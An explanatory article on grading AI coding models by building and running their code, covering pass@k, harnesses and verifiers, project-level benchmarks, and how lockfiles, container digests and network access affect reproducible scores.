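# Comparing AI models by building and running the code they write: fixed toolchains and controlled rendering

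## How generated code is scored by running it

Coding benchmarks compare AI models by giving them the same programming tasks and grading the code they write. Execution-based evaluation grades the code by running it and checking what happens, not by how it looks. The simplest version runs one short function on a handful of inputs. Newer benchmarks ask for a whole project, such as a website, a dashboard or an animated video. Before grading, the evaluator's computer has to download the project's libraries, compile the project, start it and perhaps take screenshots. These steps all involve software that the model did not write. If a library changes between March and June, the same model's score can change too. Benchmark makers therefore try to keep the surrounding software fixed, and readers can conclude less from a gap between two models' scores when it varies.

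### Why similar text is a poor test

An older way of grading compares texts. The evaluator keeps a reference answer and measures how closely the model's answer resembles it, often with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. The trouble is that a correct program can take many forms. Here is a two-line function that reports whether a whole number is even, followed by two attempts at it:

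```python
# reference
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

# answer A
def is_even(n):
    return not n & 1

# answer B
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 1
```

Answer A checks the last binary digit instead of the remainder after division by two. It is right for every whole number, though its second line has little in common with the reference. Answer B differs from the reference by one character and is wrong for every whole number. Scoring by resemblance would rank B higher, but running both on the number 4 shows that A returns the right result and B the wrong one.

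Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found the same problem in real model output. They computed BLEU scores for answers from Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and wrong answers often scored higher. Their plots cover only four randomly chosen tasks, but the problem is general because no reference text can represent every program that does the same job.

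As an alternative, they offered HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its arguments and a short description in English. The model writes the body, which must pass every unit test for that problem to count as correct. Unit tests are small checks on chosen inputs, and each problem has 7.7 on average. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing exercises. Generated code can do damage when it runs, so they ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a layer of emulation between the program and the host machine and a firewall that blocked nearly all network traffic.

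Researchers had used unit tests this way before, for instance in work on translating code between programming languages. HumanEval made the practice standard. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3, its general-purpose predecessor, solved none. Two years later, *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% for a system built around GPT-4.

However, a test suite only catches the mistakes it tests for. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval. Almost every pass rate fell under the stricter grading, and single-attempt rates fell by up to 19.3%, though the models were no worse at programming.

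### Pass@k

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. HumanEval results therefore come as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. One could generate exactly k answers and see whether any of them works, but that gives noisy numbers. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n of answers per problem (200 in their case), counted the c answers that passed, and calculated

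pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k answers, drawn at random from the n without putting any back, are all failures.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the fraction of selections with no passing answer is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 21 of them contain only failures. The fraction is 21/252, or 0.083, so pass@5 is 0.917. Calculating pass@5 from the 30% success rate as 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ gives 0.832, and this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

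The evaluator chooses k, and the choice greatly affects the score. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sampling temperature, which controls randomness, also depends on k. One of the smaller Codex models did best at pass@1 with a temperature of 0.2 and at pass@100 with 0.8, since a hundred varied guesses are more likely to include a good one. For products that have to work every time, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A model that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass^3 of about 42%, compared with a pass@3 of 98%.

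The label "pass@k" does not always refer to the same quantity. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports a "Pass@2" on Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. The model makes its second attempt after seeing the errors from the first, so the two attempts are not independent and the formula above does not apply.

### From prompt to score

HumanEval needs little more than Python and a file of tests, but whole projects need more machinery. The task format of Harbor, a framework for running coding agents, shows the parts involved. Harbor's *Task Structure* defines a task as a folder containing a written instruction, a recipe for a container (an isolated environment with its own files and software), a test script and, optionally, a reference solution (a known correct answer). A program called the harness gives the model tools, such as a terminal and a file editor, and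 runs it on the task. When the model has finished, grading code called the verifier checks the result and records a number, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. A trial is one independent attempt by one model at one task.

Anthropic calls the program around the model an "agent harness", while others call it a "scaffold". Anthropic reserves "evaluation harness" for the system that launches the tasks, records them and adds up the grades.

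Before testing any model, the evaluator runs the reference solution, a known correct answer, through the same container and verifier used for the models. If it fails, the task is broken. *kw-bench* (2026), a set of office tasks built on tax returns and accounting data, reports a perfect score for the reference solution on every task. This is a useful minimum check because it shows that the verifier accepts one correct answer, but the verifier can still reject other correct answers.

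A project goes from prompt to score in several steps, and at each step someone other than the model makes a choice that can change the result. A good example is the benchmark in *Code2Video-Compass* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which compares 18 models on writing programs that produce videos.

The process starts with the prompt, here a detailed description of the video, sometimes with a reference picture or clip. A prompt can leave out something the verifier needs. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal: if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a model can write a good script and still fail.

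The model then generates its files. In Code2Video-Compass it gets one call and no chance to run and repair the code, whereas many other benchmarks let it work in a terminal for dozens of steps. The harness also has a large effect on the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing settings within one harness can also move the score. *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on tuning such settings (not the Harbor framework), reports between 12 and 17 passes out of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for the same small model. That five-task difference could be partly luck, but Epoch AI's gaps are harder to explain that way. Epoch AI notes that the Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives scores for combinations of model and harness.

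Next, a package manager installs the project's dependencies, the outside libraries it needs to build or run. The evaluator decides which dependencies are available. When Yang and colleagues first moved Web-Bench into containers, they put all 50 projects into one image, the stored file system that containers start from, and left out an installation step. The packages for frameworks such as Next.js and Angular were missing, so the web servers could not start and those projects scored 0 out of 20 regardless of the code the model wrote. The team rebuilt the images with everything installed. Versions also matter, so many projects include a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency.

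A compiler or bundler then builds the source files into something a browser or processor can run. If a compiled copy from an earlier build is still on the disk, the tests may run on that copy and miss the model's changes. The procedure in *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, deletes stale output and rebuilds the project before testing it.

Then the program runs, and for visual work a browser or similar engine draws the result. Code2Video-Compass sends every model's project through the same renderer, Remotion, which turns web code into video. Evaluators also have to choose the window size for web pages and how long to wait for a slow program before giving up. *MV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive dashboards, fixes the window at 1920 by 1080 pixels, so it would miss a layout that breaks on a narrower screen.

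If the verifier has to download its test tools at grading time and the download fails, a model can be marked as failing a task that it solved. Partly for this reason, Harbor (2026) added an option in May to run the verifier in a separate container with the tools already installed. However, the separate verifier can check only the files that the task copies into its container, so it can't test, for example, a web server that the model left running.

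Code2Video-Compass gives a project zero on every quality measure if it fails to produce a playable video. With those zeros included, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average for overall video quality, but GPT-6 Astra would be ahead of it if the average covered only the videos that rendered.

Some of these choices affect scores more than others. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important part of the setup for tasks where models act as agents, and thinks the execution environment usually has little effect unless it is broken or lets models cheat. The Web-Bench episode fits that view, though it also shows how easily an environment can be broken by accident. Epoch AI also found that scores for openly available models vary widely with a factor outside the task folder, the company hosting the model. Scores were lower with some hosts because they cut answers short or returned errors, which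 the evaluator counted as failures in this test.

### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Part of the difficulty is that people keep the steps above fixed for different reasons but use the same few words to describe all of those reasons.

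The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* defines repeatability as re-running an experiment with the same method in the same environment and obtaining the same results. This is harder when the experiment includes a model. The designers of *kw-bench* can rebuild their task files from the same starting number and get a copy that is identical byte for byte. In two sets of runs by Yang and colleagues, the same model made its first attempts under the same conditions, with the temperature at zero to minimise random choice, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. They attribute this to the environment, for instance servers that took longer to start in one run, and not to the model's sampling. Their logs do contain such cases, but two sets of runs are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Whatever the cause, a single trial per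 task is an unreliable basis for comparing models.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, calls a result "reproduced" when a different team gets it, within a stated precision, using the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the different team builds its own materials independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped the two terms that year, so older computing papers may use them with the opposite meanings.

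*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how engineers check a benchmark after moving it to a new framework. They run the reference solutions, then run agents on both the old and new versions to see whether the scores agree. For one benchmark of 225 tasks, the comparison went through an intermediate format, with two runs for the first stage and a single run, using a different agent, for the second. If about a tenth of the tasks can switch between passing and failing by chance, one run will miss small discrepancies.

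A difference between two models' scores should come from the models, not from how the evaluator treated them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

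A comparison can be fair even if no single run repeats exactly, as long as chance variation affects all models equally and there are enough trials to average it out. A procedure can also be repeatable but unfair because it gives models different material. In the part of Code2Video-Compass that uses reference clips, the GPT and Claude models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received still frames because their interfaces did not accept video, while the other models received the video itself. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving frames to six of the models that had originally received video. Gemini 4 Argon's score for following instructions rose from 0.770 to 0.832, and GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 0.734 to 0.660. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.977 between the old order and the new.

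## Why whole projects are built and run

Benchmark makers who go to the trouble of building and running whole projects usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. People who ask a model for software want a program that works.
2. A program can fail where its parts meet, for instance at an import, in a configuration file or in data that two parts share, even if each part is fine on its own.
3. Tests of single functions cannot detect those failures.
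4. So a comparison meant to predict how useful a model will be has to build and run the whole program.

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly right. Premise 3 is too strong as stated, and the conclusion has less direct evidence than one might expect from the number of new benchmarks.

Many people ask for whole programs. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took 514 of its 1,000 requests for web pages and apps from real users. A program that fails at first can still be worth having. *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from 97,000 prompts for web pages and found that only about 15% of the pages Kimi-K2.5 wrote were usable without repair. After several rounds of automatic repair, 63,703 pages met the paper's quality bar. A benchmark that gives no credit for a broken first draft therefore understates what a model can do for someone who can ask for corrections.

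### Four kinds of task

Coding benchmarks use four kinds of task. In a function task, the model fills in one function, as in HumanEval. In a single-file task, it writes one self-contained file, typically a web page that includes its own styling and scripts. In a patch task, it changes an existing repository (a project's folder of code and settings) to fix a bug or add a feature. SWE-bench, the parent of the SWE-bench Verified set, has 2,294 of these. In a project task, the model writes a whole project from a description, including the folder layout, the list of dependencies and the build settings.

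Only project tasks test whether a model can get a project's layout and build settings right. In a patch task, people have already written working versions of these. Patch tasks still test whether parts work together, because a patch has to fit the code around it.

These kinds of task are hard to compare because benchmarks draw them from different sources. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making tasks of several sizes from the same 58 open-source repositories, in five programming languages. For a function task, they deleted the body of one function and asked the model to restore it. For a file task, they emptied all the substantial functions in one file. For a repository task, the model started with an empty folder and a written specification. The table gives their results for GPT-5.4, both called once and run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent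 (not its 2021 model of the same name).

| What GPT-5.4 had to write | Tasks | Average length | Builds | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, single call | 2,324 | 29 lines | 63.5% | 48.8% |
| One file, single call | 150 | 898 lines | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| One file, as an agent | 150 | 898 lines | 88.0% | 76.7% |
| A repository, as an agent | 58 | 2,464 lines | 63.8% | 20.7% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better on files than on functions, so length alone does not explain these numbers. One likely reason is that a model writing a whole file also sees the file's outline and writes the neighbouring functions. When the team took functions out of the generated files and retested them one by one, GPT-5.4's pass rate was 55.0%, against 50.1% for the same functions written separately. The difference was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 51.6% against 40.2%.

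Results drop steeply for whole repositories. The repositories that Codex built passed 88.5% of their tests on average, but only 12 of the 58 passed every test.

### Failures between the parts

Cookie-Bench has a simple example of parts that are each reasonable but don't work together. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a Super Mario game, and the automated evaluator gave it 8 out of 10 for functionality after checking the code and taking a first look at the page, because all the mechanics were there. When the evaluator played the game, the jump was too short to clear the first gap, so it lowered the score to 7.

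*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAL-Bench, a benchmark that sorts such failures and so helps show how common they are. It has 38 tasks and over 450 evaluation points. Each task is modelled on a real Python project, such as a Markdown converter or a job scheduler. The model gets a short description and the names of the modules it must provide, and writes the whole repository in one go, without tools. The evaluator then runs about 11 functional tests per project, all of which check behaviour from the outside. A separate score covers robustness, speed, memory use, security and maintainability. The team kept only tests that the original project passes. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, they planted two defects per task, and the functional tests caught all 76.

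None of the 16 models passed more than 45% of the functional tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 43.9%, followed by the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 43.4% and GPT-5.2 with 41.8%. Stronger models have appeared since.

In only 17.2% of the failures, the project could not be built, imported or loaded for testing. In one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of the Celery library imported a submodule that the model had never written. In the other 82.8%, the project ran but gave wrong results, crashed or hung. Some of these failures also happened between parts of the project. GPT-4o's version of the Folium mapping library, for example, lacked a method needed for combining map elements. Others were ordinary mistakes within one part. DeepSeek-V3's Markdown converter escaped HTML tags that it should have left alone, which a good unit test of a single function would have caught.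 Pan and colleagues did not count failures between parts separately from ordinary mistakes, so their figures show that failures between parts occur but not that they are the main kind. They also tried automatically patching GPT-5.2's missing dependencies and build files. Its score was 40.2% with the patches and 41.8% without them, which suggests that its main problems were not missing dependencies or build files.

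Build failures were much more common in PolyCodeEval, where between 26% and 53% of the repositories written from a specification did not build, depending on the system. Part of the difference is the programming language. A Go compiler rejects a program whose parts do not match, while in Python the mismatch often causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Between 85% and 92% of Python repositories built, compared with 25% to 58% of Go repositories, but at most 15% of the Python ones passed every test. A high build rate in Python is therefore weak evidence that the parts of a program fit together.

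### What function tests can detect

HumanEval's functions stand alone, so its tests cannot reveal a mismatch with other code. In PolyCodeEval, the evaluator puts each generated function back into its repository and rebuilds the project. More than a third of the functions that GPT-5.4 wrote in a single call failed during the rebuild, before any test ran. Function tasks can therefore reveal many mismatches if the evaluator runs the functions in place. They still cannot show whether a model would declare dependencies and lay out folders correctly, because the original developers already did both.

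A program in a single file can also have parts that clash. A web page, for example, can look right in a screenshot and then fail when someone clicks a button, resizes the window or plays the game in it. Wu and colleagues built HTMLBench to catch such failures. Its 400 prompts range from marketing pages and data charts to games and 3D scenes, and 338 of them require interaction. The tests are 6,000 small browser programs, fixed in advance, which click, type, hover, resize the window and check what happens. They avoid relying on the names of particular page elements, so models can organise their code as they like.

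Each page is scored out of 100. For an interactive page, 55 points depend on those tests, 20 on a vision model's judgement of the design, and the rest on rendering, responsiveness to input and code quality. In May 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model trained by Wu and colleagues had the highest total, 50.6, and passed 45.2% of the tests. Kimi-K2.6 followed with 49.8 and GPT-5.4 with 49.2. The leading model was trained on pages selected with the same kind of browser checks, so its small lead may not carry over to other tests. On MiniAppBench, an outside benchmark of interactive pages, it scored 81.2, behind Kimi-K2.6 at 85.5.

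HTMLBench scores also fall in a surprisingly narrow range. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 41.7, only eight points below Kimi-K2.6. On MiniAppBench, the two models were 37 points apart. HTMLBench may be missing real differences, perhaps because some of its tests reject valid pages, or MiniAppBench may exaggerate them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, running a page does not guarantee that the score will separate good models from weak ones.

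### Whether the ranking changes

One reason to build whole projects is that function tasks may rank models in a different order. PolyCodeEval gives some evidence of this. On single files, Codex with GPT-5.4 beat Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 20 percentage points (76.7% to 56.7%). On 58 whole repositories, Claude Code got 13 fully correct and Codex got 12. A difference of one repository is not enough to say that Claude Code is better at projects, but if Codex's 20-point lead had carried over, it would probably have been visible even in a sample this small. The order also changed in single calls, where GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by eight points on functions but trailed it by two on files.

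The other reason for moving to projects was that function benchmarks no longer distinguished between models. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Bench*, noted that the best HumanEval result had reached 99.4%. They argued that translating such problems into more programming languages would not help, because models do about equally well in each. On their 50 web projects, each of which would take a senior engineer four to eight hours, the best score was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

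That drop exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because the 20 tasks in a Web-Bench project build on each other and the count stops at the first failure. A model that fails the sixth task scores 5 out of 20, even if it could have done later tasks. If every task had the same independent chance of success, an 84% chance would produce a score of about 25%. Small error rates do add up in long projects, and the score reflects that, but the 25.1% is not the share of web tasks the model could do. RAL-Bench and other later project benchmarks grade the finished program instead.

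Saturation shows that benchmarks needed to get harder, but not that projects predict usefulness better than very hard functions would. The most direct evidence on that comes from Cookie-Bench, where people ranked the pages that four models had made for 132 requests. An automated judge given only the source code agreed with people's preferences in 53.8% of pairwise comparisons. Adding one screenshot raised agreement to 56.7%, and the full procedure, which uses the page and records a video, reached 61.6%. Running the page therefore helped, but only by about eight points. People also gave these preferences in a rating session, so the results don't show whether they would have kept using the pages.

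### An entry file called main.py

When a model can choose its own file names, the tests need some way to find the program. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they compared their system, ProjectGen, with three others on ten small Python projects. With the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, ProjectGen passed 52 of the 124 tests, MetaGPT passed 33, and ChatDev, which has several model-driven agents take on roles such as designer and tester, passed none. ChatDev failed them mainly because it always names its entry file `main.py`, but some projects needed a different name, and libraries often need no entry file at all.

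This is partly a coding failure, because all four systems had received a design document that named the expected files, and ChatDev did not follow it. Any other software that relied on those names would have broken too. But the fault lies with ChatDev's built-in convention, which fixes the name, and not with DeepSeek-V3. We can also tell very little from the zero about the quality of the rest of the code, though it would be easy to check by renaming the files and running the tests again. If the design document had not given any names, the fault would have been in the tests.

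To deal with this, RAL-Bench tells the model which module names to use. On one task, a library for hiding messages in images, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.17 to 0.67, mostly because the tests could find the code. When PolyCodeEval supplied the complete outline of a repository, the share of repositories Claude Code got fully right rose from 22.4% to 31.0%, but the share that built fell from 74.1% to 62.1% because the code had more to conform to.

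Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, let the generated code use its own names and adapted the tests to it. In their benchmark, RepoCraft, systems write replacements for six large Python projects, including pandas and Django, and are tested on 1,052 tasks. For each task, a language model looks for the relevant function in the generated code, checks that it does the right kind of thing and rewrites the original test to fit it. The six original projects, written by people, passed only 81.0% of the tests under the same procedure. They ought to pass nearly everything, so most of the missing 19% is probably error in the evaluation. Claude Code scored 33.9%, and the system introduced in *RPG* scored 69.7%.

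A stricter approach is to test only what a program does and ignore how it is written. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a working program and its documentation, without the source code, and asks for a new program that behaves the same. The 200 originals range from small command-line utilities to FFmpeg and SQLite. The tests compare only things like printed output and the files a program produces, so the model can pick any language and file structure, and isn't penalized for naming a file `main.py`. At launch in May 2026, none of the nine models passed all the tests for even one program. Because a benchmark can't rank models that all score zero, *ProgramBench* also reports how often a model passes at least 95% of a program's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on this looser measure, reaching it on 3% of the tasks.

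### A React project or one HTML file

Most benchmarks use one kind of task, but Cookie-Bench gave 13 models the same requests in two settings. In one, the model worked as an agent on a starter project in React, a widely used library for building web interfaces. It could edit files, install packages, run the build, search the web and generate images. In the other, it got only the request and had to answer with a single HTML file.

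Claude Opus 4.7 led in both settings, with 83.3 points for React and 84.2 for HTML, and the same four models took the top four places. The setting mattered more further down the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.9 with React and 73.5 with plain HTML, which moved it from eleventh place to ninth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 4.7 points with HTML, and Mimo-V2-Pro lost 2.4. Nine of the 13 models did better with a single HTML file, although they had no tools there and could not test their work.

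So a model's score for "making web pages" depends on the form it has to deliver them in, at least outside the top group. The reason is less clear, because the settings differ in the framework, the tools, the build step and the number of turns, and any of these could have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. A fairer test of project structure would give models the same tools in both settings. For someone choosing a model, the most useful score is the one from the setting closest to their own use.

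### Cost, noise and the number of tasks

Whole projects are expensive to generate. In PolyCodeEval, a function cost about 2 cents with a single call to GPT-5.4, and a repository cost about 26 cents with Codex. All 2,324 functions cost $46, which would have paid for about 180 repositories. Cookie-Bench spent $803 on Claude Opus 4.6 in the React setting and $315 in the HTML setting, largely because the agent in the React setting keeps rereading the project. A React request used between 30,000 and 530,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, while an HTML request used about 340. ProgramBench paid $27 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about $5,400 for one pass through the benchmark. Building and testing can cost little in comparison. PolyCodeEval did both on one local machine with 16 GB of memory.

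Chance affects a score more when there are fewer tasks. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error, a measure of the typical chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Claude Code's 22.4% on 58 repositories, that is 5.5 percentage points. For GPT-5.4's 48.8% on 2,324 functions, the formula gives 1.0 point, but the true error is somewhat larger because functions from the same repository are not independent. Running more tests on each project does little to reduce the error. One missing import can make all of a project's tests fail, so 6,000 tests on 400 pages reduce the error much less than 6,000 separate tasks would.

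Measuring similarity to a reference solution is no better a substitute for running the code with whole projects than it was with functions. When both used DeepSeek-V3, MetaGPT and ProjectGen each scored about 88 out of 100 on SketchBLEU, a version of BLEU for whole repositories, although one had passed 33 tests and the other 52. Zhao and colleagues point out that projects that do not run can score over 50.

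Noise from the evaluation can be severe. In Cookie-Bench's React setting, 79% of the failures came from the evaluation itself, for example from two programs trying to use the same network port, and 21% came from errors in the models' code. In its HTML setting, all 856 installation failures were time-outs in the grading software. RAL-Bench shows that such noise isn't inevitable. Over five runs of the benchmark for three models, the functional scores were identical each time, while running times varied by a few per cent.

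Identical reruns do not rule out variation from other sources, such as the wording of the task. When Pan and colleagues reworded the task descriptions, GPT-5.2's average rose from 41.8% to 49.2% with a paraphrase and to 49.7% with a clarified version. They call these differences small, but both increases are larger than the two-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the top model.

These objections are good reasons to keep function tasks for the checks they suit, such as whether a new version of a model has become worse at basic programming, but they are weaker reasons to avoid projects. A precise score on functions does not help much if the models rank differently on the work people want done, and evaluators can fix the port collisions and time-outs.

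## Locked dependencies and frozen environments

Port collisions and time-outs start on the evaluator's own machine. Other variation comes from outside, because the libraries that a project uses keep changing after the benchmark's release. Projects rarely ask for one exact version of a library. A JavaScript project lists the libraries it needs in a file called `package.json`, and a typical line looks like this:

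```json
"chart-library": "^4.1.0"
```

The caret in `^4.1.0` means that npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, may install version 4.1.0 or any later 4.x release. By convention, a library's developers raise the first number when a change would break existing code, so a project that works with 4.1.0 should also work with those later releases. Nothing enforces the convention, and developers don't always know what a change will break.

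Suppose an evaluator tests model A in March, when the newest release of the chart library is 4.3.0, and model B in June, when it is 4.6.0. If 4.6.0 has a bug that makes empty charts crash, B can fail with code that would have passed in March. More trials won't reveal the problem, since all of B's trials in June run on 4.6.0. The chart library's own dependencies also have version ranges, so a later install can produce a different set of packages even if nobody has edited `package.json`, as the online lesson *Lock dependency versions* points out.

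*Update from Hell* (2026) presents DepBench, a set of 203 real upgrades that broke working projects in five package ecosystems. Each project worked again once its developers' code changes were added. The researchers started with 4,660 candidates, but they also dropped those they could not validate, so 203 out of 4,660 is not the rate at which upgrades break projects. Some of the 203 may be upgrades that a caret range would have blocked.

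### Lockfiles and checksums

A lockfile prevents such changes by recording one particular install. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, it covers indirect dependencies too. Besides the version, it gives the place npm downloaded each package from and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the downloaded file:

```json
"node_modules/chart-library": {
  "version": "4.3.0",
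  "resolved": "<where npm found the file>",
  "integrity": "sha512-<checksum>"
}
```

npm can use the checksum to detect whether someone has replaced the file behind version 4.3.0, but not to restore a deleted file.

The evaluator also has to use an install command that follows the lockfile. `npm install` may update it. According to npm's documentation, `npm ci` deletes any packages already installed, never rewrites the lockfile, and stops with an error if the lockfile and `package.json` disagree. This works well for a project whose dependencies stay the same, but if a model adds a package to `package.json` by hand, the lockfile has no entry for it and `npm ci` fails for the whole project. An evaluator who uses `npm install` instead gets whatever version of the new package is current that day.

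A lockfile does not fix the version of npm itself. From version 12, npm ignores `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, an older kind of lockfile, and by default blocks installing packages directly from Git repositories. A project that relied on either can install differently, or not at all, after the evaluator updates npm. The same lockfile can also give different results on a Mac and a Linux server, because npm skips optional packages that are incompatible with the machine. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers and found wide differences in how they create lockfiles and what the files contain. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a benchmark "uses lockfiles" unless it also names the package manager and the install command.

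### Packages that the model chooses

In a project task, the model writes the list of dependencies, so the evaluator can't lock them in advance. Two studies tested these lists by running AI-written projects in clean environments.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, asked three coding agents for 100 projects each in Python, JavaScript or Java. The team's prompts all required a complete list of dependencies with versions. The team then tried each project on a freshly reset machine, installing only what the agent had listed, and 205 of the 300 ran (68.3%). Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, although the paper's subtitle is about "dependency gaps". Bugs in the code or the build files caused 50. The breakdown by agent shows 13 projects with an undeclared package, or 4.3% of the total, though the text also gives the figure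 as 13%.

Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, followed this up with 50 tasks in four languages, adding C++. They traced which packages each program loaded as it ran. In JavaScript, about 62% of the loaded packages were missing from the agent's first list. npm automatically installs whatever a listed package needs, and between 84% and 96% of the JavaScript projects still ran at the first attempt, depending on the agent. The missing packages matter more for locking, because JavaScript projects ended up with an average of 11.4 times as many installed packages as the agent had listed. Even if the agent gives an exact version for everything on its list, most of the installed packages can still change version unless a lockfile covers them.

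The lists also change from one attempt to the next. Claude Code did each task three times and never listed the same packages all three times for any task in any language. Two of its JavaScript lists for the same task typically shared only 7% of the packages that appeared on either. It also added outside packages 92% of the time on tasks that the language's built-in library could handle without them.

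An evaluator can create a lockfile as soon as the model finishes and store it with the results, so that anyone who regrades the project later uses the same package versions. But two models tested months apart may still get different versions, because each lockfile records those available on the day it was created.

### Runtimes and system libraries

A lockfile also leaves out the language runtime, such as Node.js or Python, and the operating system. Evaluators usually keep both constant by putting them in a container image. Vangala and Malik's Python image, for example, contained Ubuntu 22.04, Python 3.10, the package manager pip, their tracing tool and little else.

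Giving every model the same image is fair in one sense, but the contents of the image can still favour some models over others. C++ programs often use system libraries, such as OpenSSL for encryption, that they expect to find on the machine. Vangala and Malik's C++ image deliberately left these out, which hurt one agent far more than the others:

| Agent | C++ projects that ran at first attempt (of 50) | Failures from a missing system library | Most that could have run with those libraries installed |
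|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| Codex | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The last column, the sum of the two before it, is an upper limit because some projects might have failed for another reason even with the library installed. Gemini Code Assist won easily on the bare image, but Claude Code might have won on a fuller one. Given the error messages, the agents repaired all 33 of these failures. A benchmark that allows only one attempt should therefore tell the models what is installed, or it will partly measure how well they guess.

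System packages also change over time. Container images come from a recipe called a Dockerfile, and a line such as `apt-get install python3` installs whatever version is in Ubuntu's package archive on the day of the build. Docker's *Building best practices* shows how to request a particular version and warns about a problem with caching. Docker saves the result of each line and reuses it if the line has not changed. If one line refreshes the list of available packages and another installs them, Docker can reuse an old list and install an outdated version. Two evaluators can then build from the same recipe on the same day and get different software.

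### Image tags and digests

Most recipes start from an existing image, which they identify by a name and a tag, such as `alpine:3.21`. The publisher can move the tag to a new image at any time. In Docker's example, `alpine:3.21` refers to version 3.21.1 at first and to 3.21.4 three months later. A digest is a checksum for the image, and a recipe can include it after the tag:

```dockerfile
FROM alpine:3.21@sha256:a8560b36...
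```

If the FROM line of a Dockerfile specifies the base image by digest, Docker uses exactly that image even if the publisher moves the tag. This fixes only the starting point, because later lines may still install current packages each time someone rebuilds the image. To freeze the whole environment, the evaluator has to build the image once, store the finished copy and publish its digest.

*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) notes that stored images are large, hard to inspect and usually tied to one type of processor, and that they disappear if nobody archives them. It would be more convenient to keep only the recipe and rebuild the image when needed. The paper distinguishes three standards for a rebuild. The strictest requires the new image to match the old one bit for bit, the middle one requires the same software in the same versions,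 and the loosest requires only that the build finish.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) reports that only 56.1% of the projects it sampled had a Dockerfile that could be built, and that very few of those produced identical images twice. However, a benchmark doesn't require bit-for-bit identical images. Of the images the study inspected, 43% differed in their system logs, which would rarely affect a score, and 20% differed in their compiled programs, which might.

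To measure how rebuilding images affects grades, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, regraded the saved patches from 1,929 old evaluations of a self-improving coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. They graded the patches three times with the original images and three times with rebuilt ones. The majority verdict changed in 16 cases, or 0.83%. The best version of the agent stayed the best, but it had solved 100 of 200 tasks to the runner-up's 87, and changing 0.83% of verdicts would affect fewer than two tasks in 200. Rebuilding could still reverse the order of two models one task apart.

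### Network access

A stored image does not protect a task from outside changes if the task uses the internet. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) explains that each task in version 2.0 of the benchmark has its own environment. The maintainers stored finished images of these environments, but according to the version 2.1 release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), containers could reach the internet, and in nine tasks something outside the image changed after release.

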